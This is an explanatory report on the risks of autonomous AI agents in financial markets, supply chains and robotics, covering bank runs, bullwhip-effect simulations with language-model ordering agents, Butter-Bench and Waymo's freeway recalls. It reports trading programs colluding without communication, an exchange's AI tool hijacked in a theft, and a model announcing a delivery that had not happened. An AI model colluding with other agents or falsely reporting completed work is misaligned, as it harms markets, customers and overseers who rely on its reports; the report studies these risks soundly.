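The simulation had only a few informed traders, and they had a very long time to learn. In a real market, a newcomer could trade aggressively and take the profits the others were leaving. The programs were also much simpler than language models, which don't normally learn from millions of their own trades. So the study shows that collusion without communication is possible, but not that it is common. Even the possibility is a problem for competition law, which usually requires an agreement, because these programs colluded without one.

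### How regulators are responding

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It also warned that common technologies and providers were making financial firms more interconnected. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited, and it wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

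One of its concerns is that agents could move deposits too quickly for banks and regulators to respond, even if every agent does what its owner wants. Bank runs are already fast. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank failed the next day. Those customers had to hear the rumours and decide to act, whereas an agent told to move savings out of any bank in trouble could act within seconds of a news report. If the report were false, a million such agents could ruin a healthy bank before it had time to deny it.

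In April, the Bank rejected an accusation by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Breeden has also raised the idea of market-wide kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. A switch that stopped only agents could make prices fall further if agents were doing much of the buying. This happened in the flash crash, when many automated firms stopped trading by themselves and the lack of buyers deepened the fall.

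The FCA is concerned mainly with individual firms and their customers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes the position the regulator published in November. A technology company must work out whether it needs authorisation for what its agent does, such as giving regulated financial advice, arranging a loan or facilitating payments. It may have to check again whenever it adds a feature, since an app that only displays account balances can become a regulated service when it starts to move money. Banks and other regulated firms remain accountable for their agents, including those they buy from outside suppliers.

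Customers must also understand how much authority they are delegating. The FCA's advice to consumers describes several options, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within limits set in advance. Anthropic's experience with permission requests suggests that people asked to approve every transaction will soon stop reading the requests, so a monthly limit of £200 may protect a customer better than 50 requests for approval.

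Holding firms accountable gives them a good reason to prevent mistakes like Knight's, because the firm at fault pays for most of the damage. It does much less to prevent herding. After a crash, each of the ten funds could show that its agent had followed reasonable instructions, and no fund could have prevented the crash by changing its own agent. The FCA's *The Mills Review* recognises this problem and expects risks to shift from harm within single firms towards harm across the system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them. Regulators therefore need to know how alike the agents at different firms are, which no single firm can tell them.

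### Which losses can be reversed, and who pays

A financial record is easy to change, but the money behind it may be gone.

| What happens | Can someone reverse it? | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys the wrong item by card | Often, through a refund or a card dispute | The customer, unless the shop or card issuer refunds it |
| An agent sends a British bank transfer to a fraudster | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the money in time | The banks or the customer, depending on whether refund rules apply |
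| A program buys shares at a poor price | Only if the price was clearly wrong | The firm or investor that placed the order |
| A thief takes cryptocurrency | Rarely | The exchange or its customers |
| Many agents sell at once | Only the most extreme trades | Investors who sold at the bottom |

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. An investor whose shares had sold for 55% less than their price a few minutes earlier could not get the sale reversed. Knight got even less relief, because the exchange cancelled its trades in only six stocks. Cancelling more would have shifted some of Knight's loss to people who had traded with it in good faith.

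A newer problem is who is liable when an AI agent makes a wrong or fraudulent payment, which Breeden lists among the biggest unresolved issues. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Those rules were written for cases where a person is deceived. If a customer's agent pays a fake invoice, the bank might argue that the customer never made the decision, and the customer might argue that the agent's maker is at fault. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change.

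Cryptocurrency offers the least protection, since no bank can recall a transfer. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to the company. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not need AI.

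The theft therefore shows what an attacker can gain by taking over a tool that a firm already trusts. It is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes. A café's agent may be just as easy to hijack, but it can't give a thief access to billions of dollars. An exchange has to limit what its tools can reach even if they have never made a serious error.

Banks also have a financial reason to limit agents. Some have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. A bank has little to gain from letting in an agent it didn't choose if it might have to refund the agent's payments. If new rules made the agent's supplier share the cost of refunds, banks would have less reason to refuse access, and suppliers would have more reason to set low spending limits.

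## Supply chains: errors that grow from firm to firm

A supply chain is the series of firms that make a product and move it to the customer. Each firm orders from the one before it, so a mistaken order can affect companies that have no agents. In 2026, agents in supply chains mostly handle paperwork and small purchases. There is less evidence than in finance about how much they are allowed to decide alone, because nobody seems to have published a survey as detailed as the Bank of England's. Many of the figures come from Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies, or from firms that sell agents.

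### What agents do in supply chains

In April, Gartner (2026) estimated that 5% of enterprises had adopted agentic features in their supply chain software by 2025, and forecast that 60% would by 2030. It expects firms to deploy these features more slowly than vendors release them.

Gartner expects firms to let software resolve many supply chain disruptions but make few planning decisions. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that firms will resolve 60% of disruptions without human intervention by 2031. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports a more cautious forecast from October that, by 2030, only 5% of organisations that automate some of their planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. These forecasts could both come true, since many disruptions are minor and software may be able to rebook a late truck without changing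 any plan. Gartner expects firms to automate routine restocking first and to keep human judgement for decisions such as how much stock to hold. In its survey of 243 senior leaders at large organisations, 83% said they had already spent at least $3 million on automating planning, so heavy spending is a poor indicator of how much firms will let the software decide.

The individual cases also suggest that agents have limited authority. *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft uses more than 25 agents in its supply chain to detect freight errors and prevent shortages, and that the chemical company Dow has agents for freight invoices. In November, the food company GrubMarket introduced an agent that drafts purchase orders for food distributors, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*.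 An employee can check each draft before it goes to a supplier, though a busy buyer may not read every one closely. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) finds that purchasing tools mostly automate small purchases and administrative work, such as matching invoices and chasing approvals.

### Negotiating with suppliers

Software has more authority in negotiations over small contracts. Walmart used software from the start-up Pactum to negotiate with its "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts are too small to get much attention from human buyers (Fortune, 2021). Pactum later said that its software had negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. About 75% of suppliers reportedly preferred the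 chatbot to a human. Walmart was still using Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts in July 2026 (Procurement Magazine, 2026). According to a June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) that promotes Pactum, the software works within defined rules, and important suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement.

Walmart's case shows that a large company will let software settle terms with other firms. The evidence that this works well is weaker, because the savings figure comes from the software's seller and doesn't show whether suppliers later raised their prices. Walmart's savings may also be unusual. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, who said AI was delivering less value in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other areas.

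Some reports also group agents with older automation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* says that Walmart, Maersk and Google have automated negotiations over purchases ranging from parcel delivery to food for ships' crews. Its figures, such as Maersk's 10,000 auctions by June 2023, are for online auctions, where suppliers bid against each other under fixed rules, which doesn't require an agent. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that agents are now closing deals at scale while companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

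Small contracts limit the loss from a single mistake, but the software can repeat that mistake across many contracts. If it agrees to a payment term that costs Walmart $5,000 in each of 2,000 contracts, Walmart loses $10 million. A human buyer making the same mistake would probably sign far fewer contracts before someone noticed.

### The bullwhip effect

A sensible order can still cause trouble for suppliers further up the chain. Executives at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers diapers, noticed that parents bought diapers at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a lot, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, lists five main causes: demand forecasts, delivery times, orders in large batches, expected shortages and changing prices.

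*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much the first two contribute. In its model, a shop forecasts each week's demand by averaging the last p weeks. Deliveries take L weeks, so the shop orders enough to have L weeks of forecast demand on its shelves or on the way.

Suppose the shop averages its last five weeks of sales, deliveries take four weeks, and it normally sells 100 boxes a week. One week it sells 110. The average rises by 2 boxes, so the target rises by 8. The shop orders 118 boxes, 110 to replace what it sold and 8 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the target falls by 8, so the shop orders only 92 boxes even though it sold 100.

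One week's extra sales therefore affect two orders. They raise the first by 1 + L/p times the extra sales and lower the second by L/p times. If demand in different weeks is uncorrelated, the variance of the orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is at least this multiple of the variance of demand:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 4 and p = 5, the factor is 3.88, so orders swing about twice as widely as sales. This is a minimum, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock each week will order more erratically. Halving the delivery time or averaging ten weeks instead of five would reduce the factor to 2.12, but a shop that averages more weeks takes longer to notice a real change in demand. A shop that never changed its target would not amplify demand, but it would run short if sales rose permanently.

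The effect grows when the next firm bases its forecast on the shop's orders. In the simplest version of the model, the factors multiply. If every firm can see what customers buy, L in the formula is instead the sum of the delivery times. The table uses the same four-week deliveries and five-week averages at every firm.

| Firms between the customer and the order | Order variance if each firm sees only the orders it receives | Order variance if all firms see customer demand |
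|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 times demand variance | 3.9 times |
| 2 | 15 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 58 times | 17 times |

Chen and colleagues concluded that sharing information reduces the bullwhip effect but does not eliminate it. The effect can occur even when no firm has made a mistake, so a factory that receives a huge order can't easily tell whether an agent has gone wrong, demand has jumped or several firms have updated their forecasts.

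### Agents in the beer game

People usually make the bullwhip effect worse. Business schools demonstrate this with the beer game, a simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take time. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill. Many players forget about beer already on its way and order more.

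In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models incurred about twice the students' costs, but GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower. Students are a reasonable comparison because earlier research found that experienced managers get similar results.

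The averages hide large differences between runs. The researchers repeated the 25-week game 30 times with the same instructions and the same customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

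Small differences in the retailer's orders from run to run became large ones at the factory, and they grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought the same amount every week. Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and using the most common one didn't help, so the problem was probably a weak ordering strategy and not just random variation in its answers.

Training on simulated games helped only when one model learned from the experience of all four positions. Training a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone made the chain perform worse than no training. Real supply chains could have the same problem, because each firm has its own agent and mainly cares about its own costs. A spending limit is easier to introduce because it doesn't require firms to cooperate. Limiting the agents' spending reduced Qwen's variation between runs from 26% to 12% and its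 highest cost by 45%. However, a limit that is too tight would also stop a firm from responding to a genuine jump in demand.

These models are now old, but newer small models have also produced large swings in orders. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna in a similar four-company game. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. A standard formula that restocks to a target also did badly, producing order variance about 6 to 7 times that of demand at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. Much of the agents' variation came from ordering in batches. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although large orders were no cheaper.

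This experiment can't show which model is best. It used only three sequences of customer demand, and when Amar repeated GPT-6 Luna's games with the same sequences, one company's result changed by a factor of 17. Some early results were also wrong because the software recorded failed connections to the models as decisions to order nothing. A firm that tests an agent once could easily draw the wrong conclusion, even from a realistic supply chain simulation.

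### Agents and typhoon warnings

More capable models can keep orders steady in normal conditions and still overreact to a warning. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, all four agents learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

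Without a typhoon, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand. The models also incurred lower costs than a rule based on how people had played earlier beer games, but higher costs than a simple restocking formula. The agents had information about how demand varied, which may explain why they did so much better than Amar's.

The researchers compared the agents' response to the warning with a formula in which only the importer builds up extra stock, equal to the amount it can expect to lose.

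| Model | Cost above the formula's in normal weather | Extra orders after the warnings, as a multiple of the formula's | Change in average cost caused by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 2.4 | +169 |

The extra orders are for cases where the update raised the chance of closure. The warnings clearly raised costs for the two Claude models, but the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. The best formula had the importer order half the expected loss. It saved about 6 in a larger set of 1,000 simulations, so even a perfect response would not have saved much.

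Sonnet did worst because of shortages. In the runs where the typhoon hit after a raised warning, its wholesaler bought up the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled. The importer couldn't restock quickly because the port was closed for three days and then cleared its queue slowly. All four firms had reacted to the same signal, as in the correlated failures that worry financial regulators.

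Each order could still look reasonable to someone who checked it. On day 11, Sonnet's retailer ordered slightly more than average demand, with the stated aim "to build a small buffer". A manager at the retailer would probably have approved that. The harm came from several firms ordering extra at once, which no single manager could see.

The experiment used a low reasoning setting, one version of the instructions and only ten sequences of customer demand. More reasoning or better instructions might reduce the overreaction. Joo and colleagues recommend that firms test agents on false alarms as well as real closures, because false alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the losses.

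### Whether sharing information helps

Chen and colleagues' formula suggests that every firm should know what customers are buying. Long and colleagues found that showing all four agents the current week's demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied cut costs by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but newer models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. Data on stock and incoming deliveries helped little and often made the swings larger.

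That last result is surprising, because forgetting about deliveries on the way is the classic human mistake in the beer game. Sonnet made the same mistake in the typhoon experiment, although its instructions included the number of units on the way. Joo and colleagues suggest giving agents a single number that combines stock, backlog and deliveries on the way, but have not tested this. In Amar's game, the agents used a public message board mainly to share orders, stock levels and forecasts, yet orders still swung widely. Amar did not run the game without the board, so the swings might have been even larger without it.

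Agents may also do better with a formula than with more raw data. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard restocking formula and a language model on 1,320 inventory problems, some based on real sales. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash did better than the formula, and it did better still when it could see the formula's recommendation and override it. The formula was better at arithmetic and less likely to mistake random variation for a trend. The model could detect real changes in demand and use general knowledge, such as the fact that people buy more swimwear in summer.

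The researchers then had 69 people play three inventory games each.

| Who decided | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Model, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the model's advice | 0.534 |

People improved the results when they made the final decision on every order, partly because they noticed lost deliveries that the model had missed. Occasional guidance did not help. This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of orders, but participants managed only one product at a time. A buyer who has to approve 5,000 orders a day will probably behave more like the Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests.

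### What happened at Nike and Cisco

Nike had a similar problem long before language models existed. In February 2001, it announced that new planning software from i2 Technologies had contributed to a shortfall of about $100 million in quarterly sales, and its shares fell by about a fifth. The software, which forecast demand and planned factory production, had ordered too many of some slow-selling shoes and too few of some popular ones. According to later press accounts, Nike had worked around the main faults by November 2000, but factories had already made the wrong shoes.

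Nike blamed i2's software, while i2 said Nike had customised it too heavily and introduced it too quickly. Either way, an order for the wrong shoe looked as valid in the system as an order for the right one, and the mistake became obvious only when the shoes failed to sell. A firm that tests an agent for three months could miss its mistakes if the firm's products take six months to reach the shops.

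Large errors can occur even if the planning software works as intended. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. During an earlier shortage, customers had ordered the same equipment from several sellers to be sure of getting it, and Cisco had treated much of this as real demand. When the market fell, Cisco was left with parts that nobody wanted. An agent that reads a rumour of a shortage and orders early could contribute to the same problem much faster than a human buyer.

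Nike and Cisco could absorb their losses, and their customers could wait for shoes and network equipment or buy them elsewhere. The same kind of mistake would be worse in medicine or food.

### Snacks, medicines and firms that never chose an agent

If an agent orders ten times as many snacks as an office needs, somebody notices the boxes the day they arrive. The office can return them or order less next month. The wholesaler serves many other offices, so one odd order hardly affects its forecasts.

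One hospital's drug order can affect patients at other hospitals. Suppose ten hospital groups each need 10,000 doses of a drug a week, and the only manufacturer makes 100,000. After a report of a possible shortage, agents at three of the groups each order 20,000 doses. Orders now total 130,000, so the manufacturer fills 77% of each one. The three groups receive about 15,400 doses each. The other seven receive about 7,700 each, which is 23% less than they need, even though production has not fallen and no extra patients have become ill.

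Researchers have seen part of this in a simulation. Joo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which language models bought drugs for hospitals and received early alerts about shortages. The alerts more than doubled stockpiling but left total supply largely unchanged. Nobody seems to have documented a real drug shortage caused by an agent, and human buyers also hoard. Agents could still make hoarding faster and more common if many hospitals used similar models that received the same alerts.

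The stakes in supplying food fall between those of selling snacks and supplying medicine. Shoppers can usually replace one food with another, but replacing a drug is rarely as easy. However, a distributor can't hold months of fresh lettuce, so excess stock spoils within days and a shortfall soon leaves shelves empty. GrubMarket's decision to let staff check each purchase order therefore matters more for fresh produce than for canned goods.

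The other firms in the chain have few ways to protect themselves. When the café's agent Mona bought 6,000 napkins, the café bore most of the cost. But a supplier that hires workers and buys materials for a mistaken order may lose money even if it never agreed to deal with an agent. Contracts can make the buyer pay for cancelled orders, but a hospital would still lack the drugs that had gone to another hospital.

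Firms may also have fewer employees to catch mistakes. *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026) reports that nearly half of supply chains have cut staff over the past two years, by an average of 10.5%, and that Gartner considers AI the main reason. Two-thirds of supply chain leaders said the cuts were concentrated at entry level. Software may do some of this entry-level work just as well, but junior planners are often the people who see individual orders and notice when one looks wrong.

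Supply chains do give people more time than financial markets to correct a mistake. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, but ordered goods may take days to leave the warehouse, and the buyer can cancel the order until then. Spare stock adds to that time. In the typhoon simulation, the restocking formula kept only about one day's extra stock at each firm below the factory, so a three-day port closure led to shortages all the way to the retailer. Stock costs money, however, and an agent told to cut costs may reduce the stock that would protect the firm from its next mistake.

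Suppliers can check unusual orders before shipping them. A manufacturer could hold any order at least twice the buyer's normal size until a person at the buyer confirms it. This would catch an agent that had confused boxes with single items, but it wouldn't stop a hospital that wanted the extra doses. To discourage hoarding, the manufacturer could ration a scarce drug according to what each buyer bought before the alert. In the example above, all ten hospital groups would then receive the 10,000 doses they needed.

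## Robotics: physical harm and staged release

A person standing a metre from a moving robot may have less than a second to get out of the way, while a buyer may have days to cancel a mistaken order. An injury also can't be undone with a refund, a backup or a cancelled trade, so firms that use robots have to prevent the kinds of mistakes that other firms could correct afterwards.

### How a robot differs from a software agent

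A coding agent can think for a minute before it runs a command without the code changing, but a robot's surroundings keep changing while it decides. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* experiment (2025), the company's researchers programmed robot dogs. One team told its dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone.

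Safety standards for industrial robots include a way to calculate how far a moving robot must stay from people. In simplified form, the distance is:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d

Here v_h is how fast a person might walk towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is its reaction time, t_s is its braking time, and d is its braking distance. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake. If a sensor triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds, the two must stay 1.1 metres apart. If the robot has to wait three seconds for a language model to recognise the person, the distance is about 8.6 metres, which is longer than most rooms. A language model can decide which shelf the robot should visit, but a much faster system has to stop the robot from hitting people.

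Trials are also slow. A developer can run thousands of copies of a software agent overnight, but a robot trial needs a robot, a room and usually someone to reset the room afterwards. Tests of mobile robots are especially hard because they take a long time to build and run, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Simulations are faster but leave out much of the disorder of a real building.

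Results from one place may not apply in another. One team in Anthropic's experiment had a green beach ball and trained its software to recognise green balls. The software worked well in testing but at first failed to find the ball on a patch of green artificial grass. Changing the robot's body can matter as much, since a plan that suits a robot with legs may cause one with wheels to fall down the stairs.

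### Which parts of an agent's record apply

Many robots use two models. A language model, the planner, chooses the next step, such as "take the cup to the kitchen". A second model, the executor, turns that step into movements of the joints and gripper. Evidence from office agents applies mainly to the planner.

| Evidence from software and office work | What it suggests about a robot |
|---|---|
| Agents act on requests from people other than their user | The planner may take instructions from a passer-by |
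| Agents forget rules and earlier decisions | The planner may forget that a corridor is closed |
| Agents invent facts | The robot may report a delivery it never made |
| Agents write good code | They can probably write much of a robot's software |
| Agents rarely handle objects or move around people | Almost nothing about grip, balance, force or reaction time |

Even the evidence about planning may not carry over if the robot uses a different model. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) note in *Butter-Bench* that robotics companies use planning models much smaller than the best available ones, partly because small models respond faster. The robot maker Figure used one with 7 billion parameters. A firm that gets good results from a large model in its accounts department therefore learns little about the planner in its warehouse robot.

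### A robot that passes the butter

Andon Labs' Butter-Bench tests the planner separately. Its robot is a small wheeled machine with a camera, laser scanner and tray but no arms, so it needs no executor. The language model receives pictures and a map, then chooses simple actions such as driving forward, turning or sending a message. In the full task, it must collect butter from the kitchen, deliver it to a person and return to its charger within 15 minutes. Five other tasks test parts of this job. Six models attempted each task five times, and three people controlled the same robot through a web page without knowing the tasks or layout in advance.

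| Who controlled the robot | Found the packages | Noticed that the user had moved | Waited for the user to take the butter | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 67% | 95% |

The models did worst when they had to keep track of people. In 30 attempts, none detected that the user had left the marked desk. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. This is only annoying with butter, but a hospital robot that did the same with medicine could leave a patient without a dose.

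Some of the failures were physical. Models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Later, one model moved closer to some stairs to take a picture for a warning to the researchers, and rolled off the edge. Warning them was the right response, and the model would probably have got full marks on a test of its written answers.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, scored lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8 successes out of 30 compared with 12. Sharrock and colleagues infer that this kind of training does not improve practical intelligence, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the models and the people is too large for chance to explain, although the test covered only one robot in one building.

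The benchmark's scoring also may not match what a robot's owner wants. Claude Opus 4.1 had a tentative idea of which bag held the butter, but it got lost while trying to look more closely and gave no answer. This counted as a failure. In a building full of people, a robot that gives up when unsure is often better than one that guesses.

### How quickly the software side improved

All the models tested in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's experiment shows how much can change in that time. In August 2025, eight researchers with little robotics experience formed two teams, one of which could use Claude. Each team had to connect to a robot dog, write software to control it and make it fetch a ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

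Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

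Claude still could not make the dog fetch the ball. It could position the dog behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring it back. People learned to do this by hand, watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

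Coding skill therefore carried over to the parts of the job that involved only coding. It helped much less with the push, where the robot had to respond continuously to a moving object. Firms may soon find it easy to connect an agent to a robot, well before the agent can control it safely near people. A failed push also did no harm in this test, because the object was a beach ball.

### Where general-purpose robots work

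General-purpose robots can learn many tasks, unlike a welding arm that repeats one movement, but their best-documented jobs have been narrow. Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, began paid work in 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. It lifts plastic boxes from mobile carts and puts them on a conveyor belt. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes. It worked in a separate area that people stayed out of while it was moving.

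That same month, Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto welding fixtures at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Its target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. Robots that only just met this target would misplace up to 900 of 90,000 parts. A factory can tolerate that if someone notices and straightens them, but nobody would accept a robot that bumped into a worker once in every 100 movements.

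Homes are harder because no fence separates the robot from people and every kitchen is different. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025. At the time, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned, which can make a robot useful in a home long before it can work there alone.

Most paid work by general-purpose robots in late 2026 probably still resembles warehouse and factory jobs, since repetitive tasks are easier to learn and keeping people out of the work area removes most of the danger to them. Inside that area, a robot may have a lot of autonomy, such as lifting boxes without asking anyone, but the stakes stay low because people are kept away. A good record there shows that the robot can move boxes, but it gives almost no evidence of how safely the robot would behave if the firm let people into the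 area.

### Waymo's record in cities

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best-measured record of any robots that work among the public. Because their software, sensors and maps are only for driving, that record is weak evidence about a language model that controls a warehouse robot, but it is useful for understanding how a machine can gain authority in stages.

A person can't approve every steering decision a driverless car makes, so Waymo expands its cars' authority by adding places and conditions where they may drive without a human driver. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024, then added other cities. Employees started riding on Phoenix freeways without a driver in January 2024, nearly two years before the public could. Waymo started public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according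 to Fox News. Google started the project in 2009, so this pace fits the prediction that adoption is slow where errors can cause serious harm.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, although deaths are so rare that measuring their rate precisely would take billions of miles.

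An independent study of four cities by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, very close to Waymo's own figure.

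Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied a lot between cities. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had slightly more, though the sample was small. Someone using the Phoenix result to predict San Francisco's would have been right that Waymo would crash less, but would have overestimated the benefit by more than a factor of two. Both places are cities, so we should expect a larger error when the type of road also changes.

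### What happened on freeways

The first known problems came five months after public freeway rides began. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

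The update did not solve the problem. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

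Waymo then stopped all its US freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving on city streets. California had withdrawn authority for one kind of driving without banning the cars, which a regulator can do more easily when a company has expanded in stages.

### What city driving had and had not predicted

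Waymo's city record suggested that its cars would be good at avoiding crashes, and nothing in the freeway incidents contradicts that. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane cases. But 24 cases without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of about 12% per case, and possibly more, since several cars entered the same zones on the same day. Workers may also have prevented some collisions by getting out of the way.

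Waymo's driving record in cities had not predicted that its cars would repeatedly enter closed lanes. A crash rate can't reveal this kind of mistake, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the total. To get a useful warning, Waymo would have needed to count how often its cars entered closed roads in cities and measure how close they came to people, much as nuclear regulators study precursors to accidents.

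An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers using crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Those rates can't show whether Waymo is safer than a human at 65 miles per hour. A car at that speed has nearly seven times the kinetic energy and braking distance that it has at 25 miles per hour.

Freeways can also make two safety rules conflict. According to NHTSA's report, part of the problem was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Steering away from a hazard is usually sensible, but not when the only way around it is through an area with construction workers. In a city, a car facing such a conflict can often slow to walking pace while its software selects a response, but slowing that much on a freeway risks a collision from behind.

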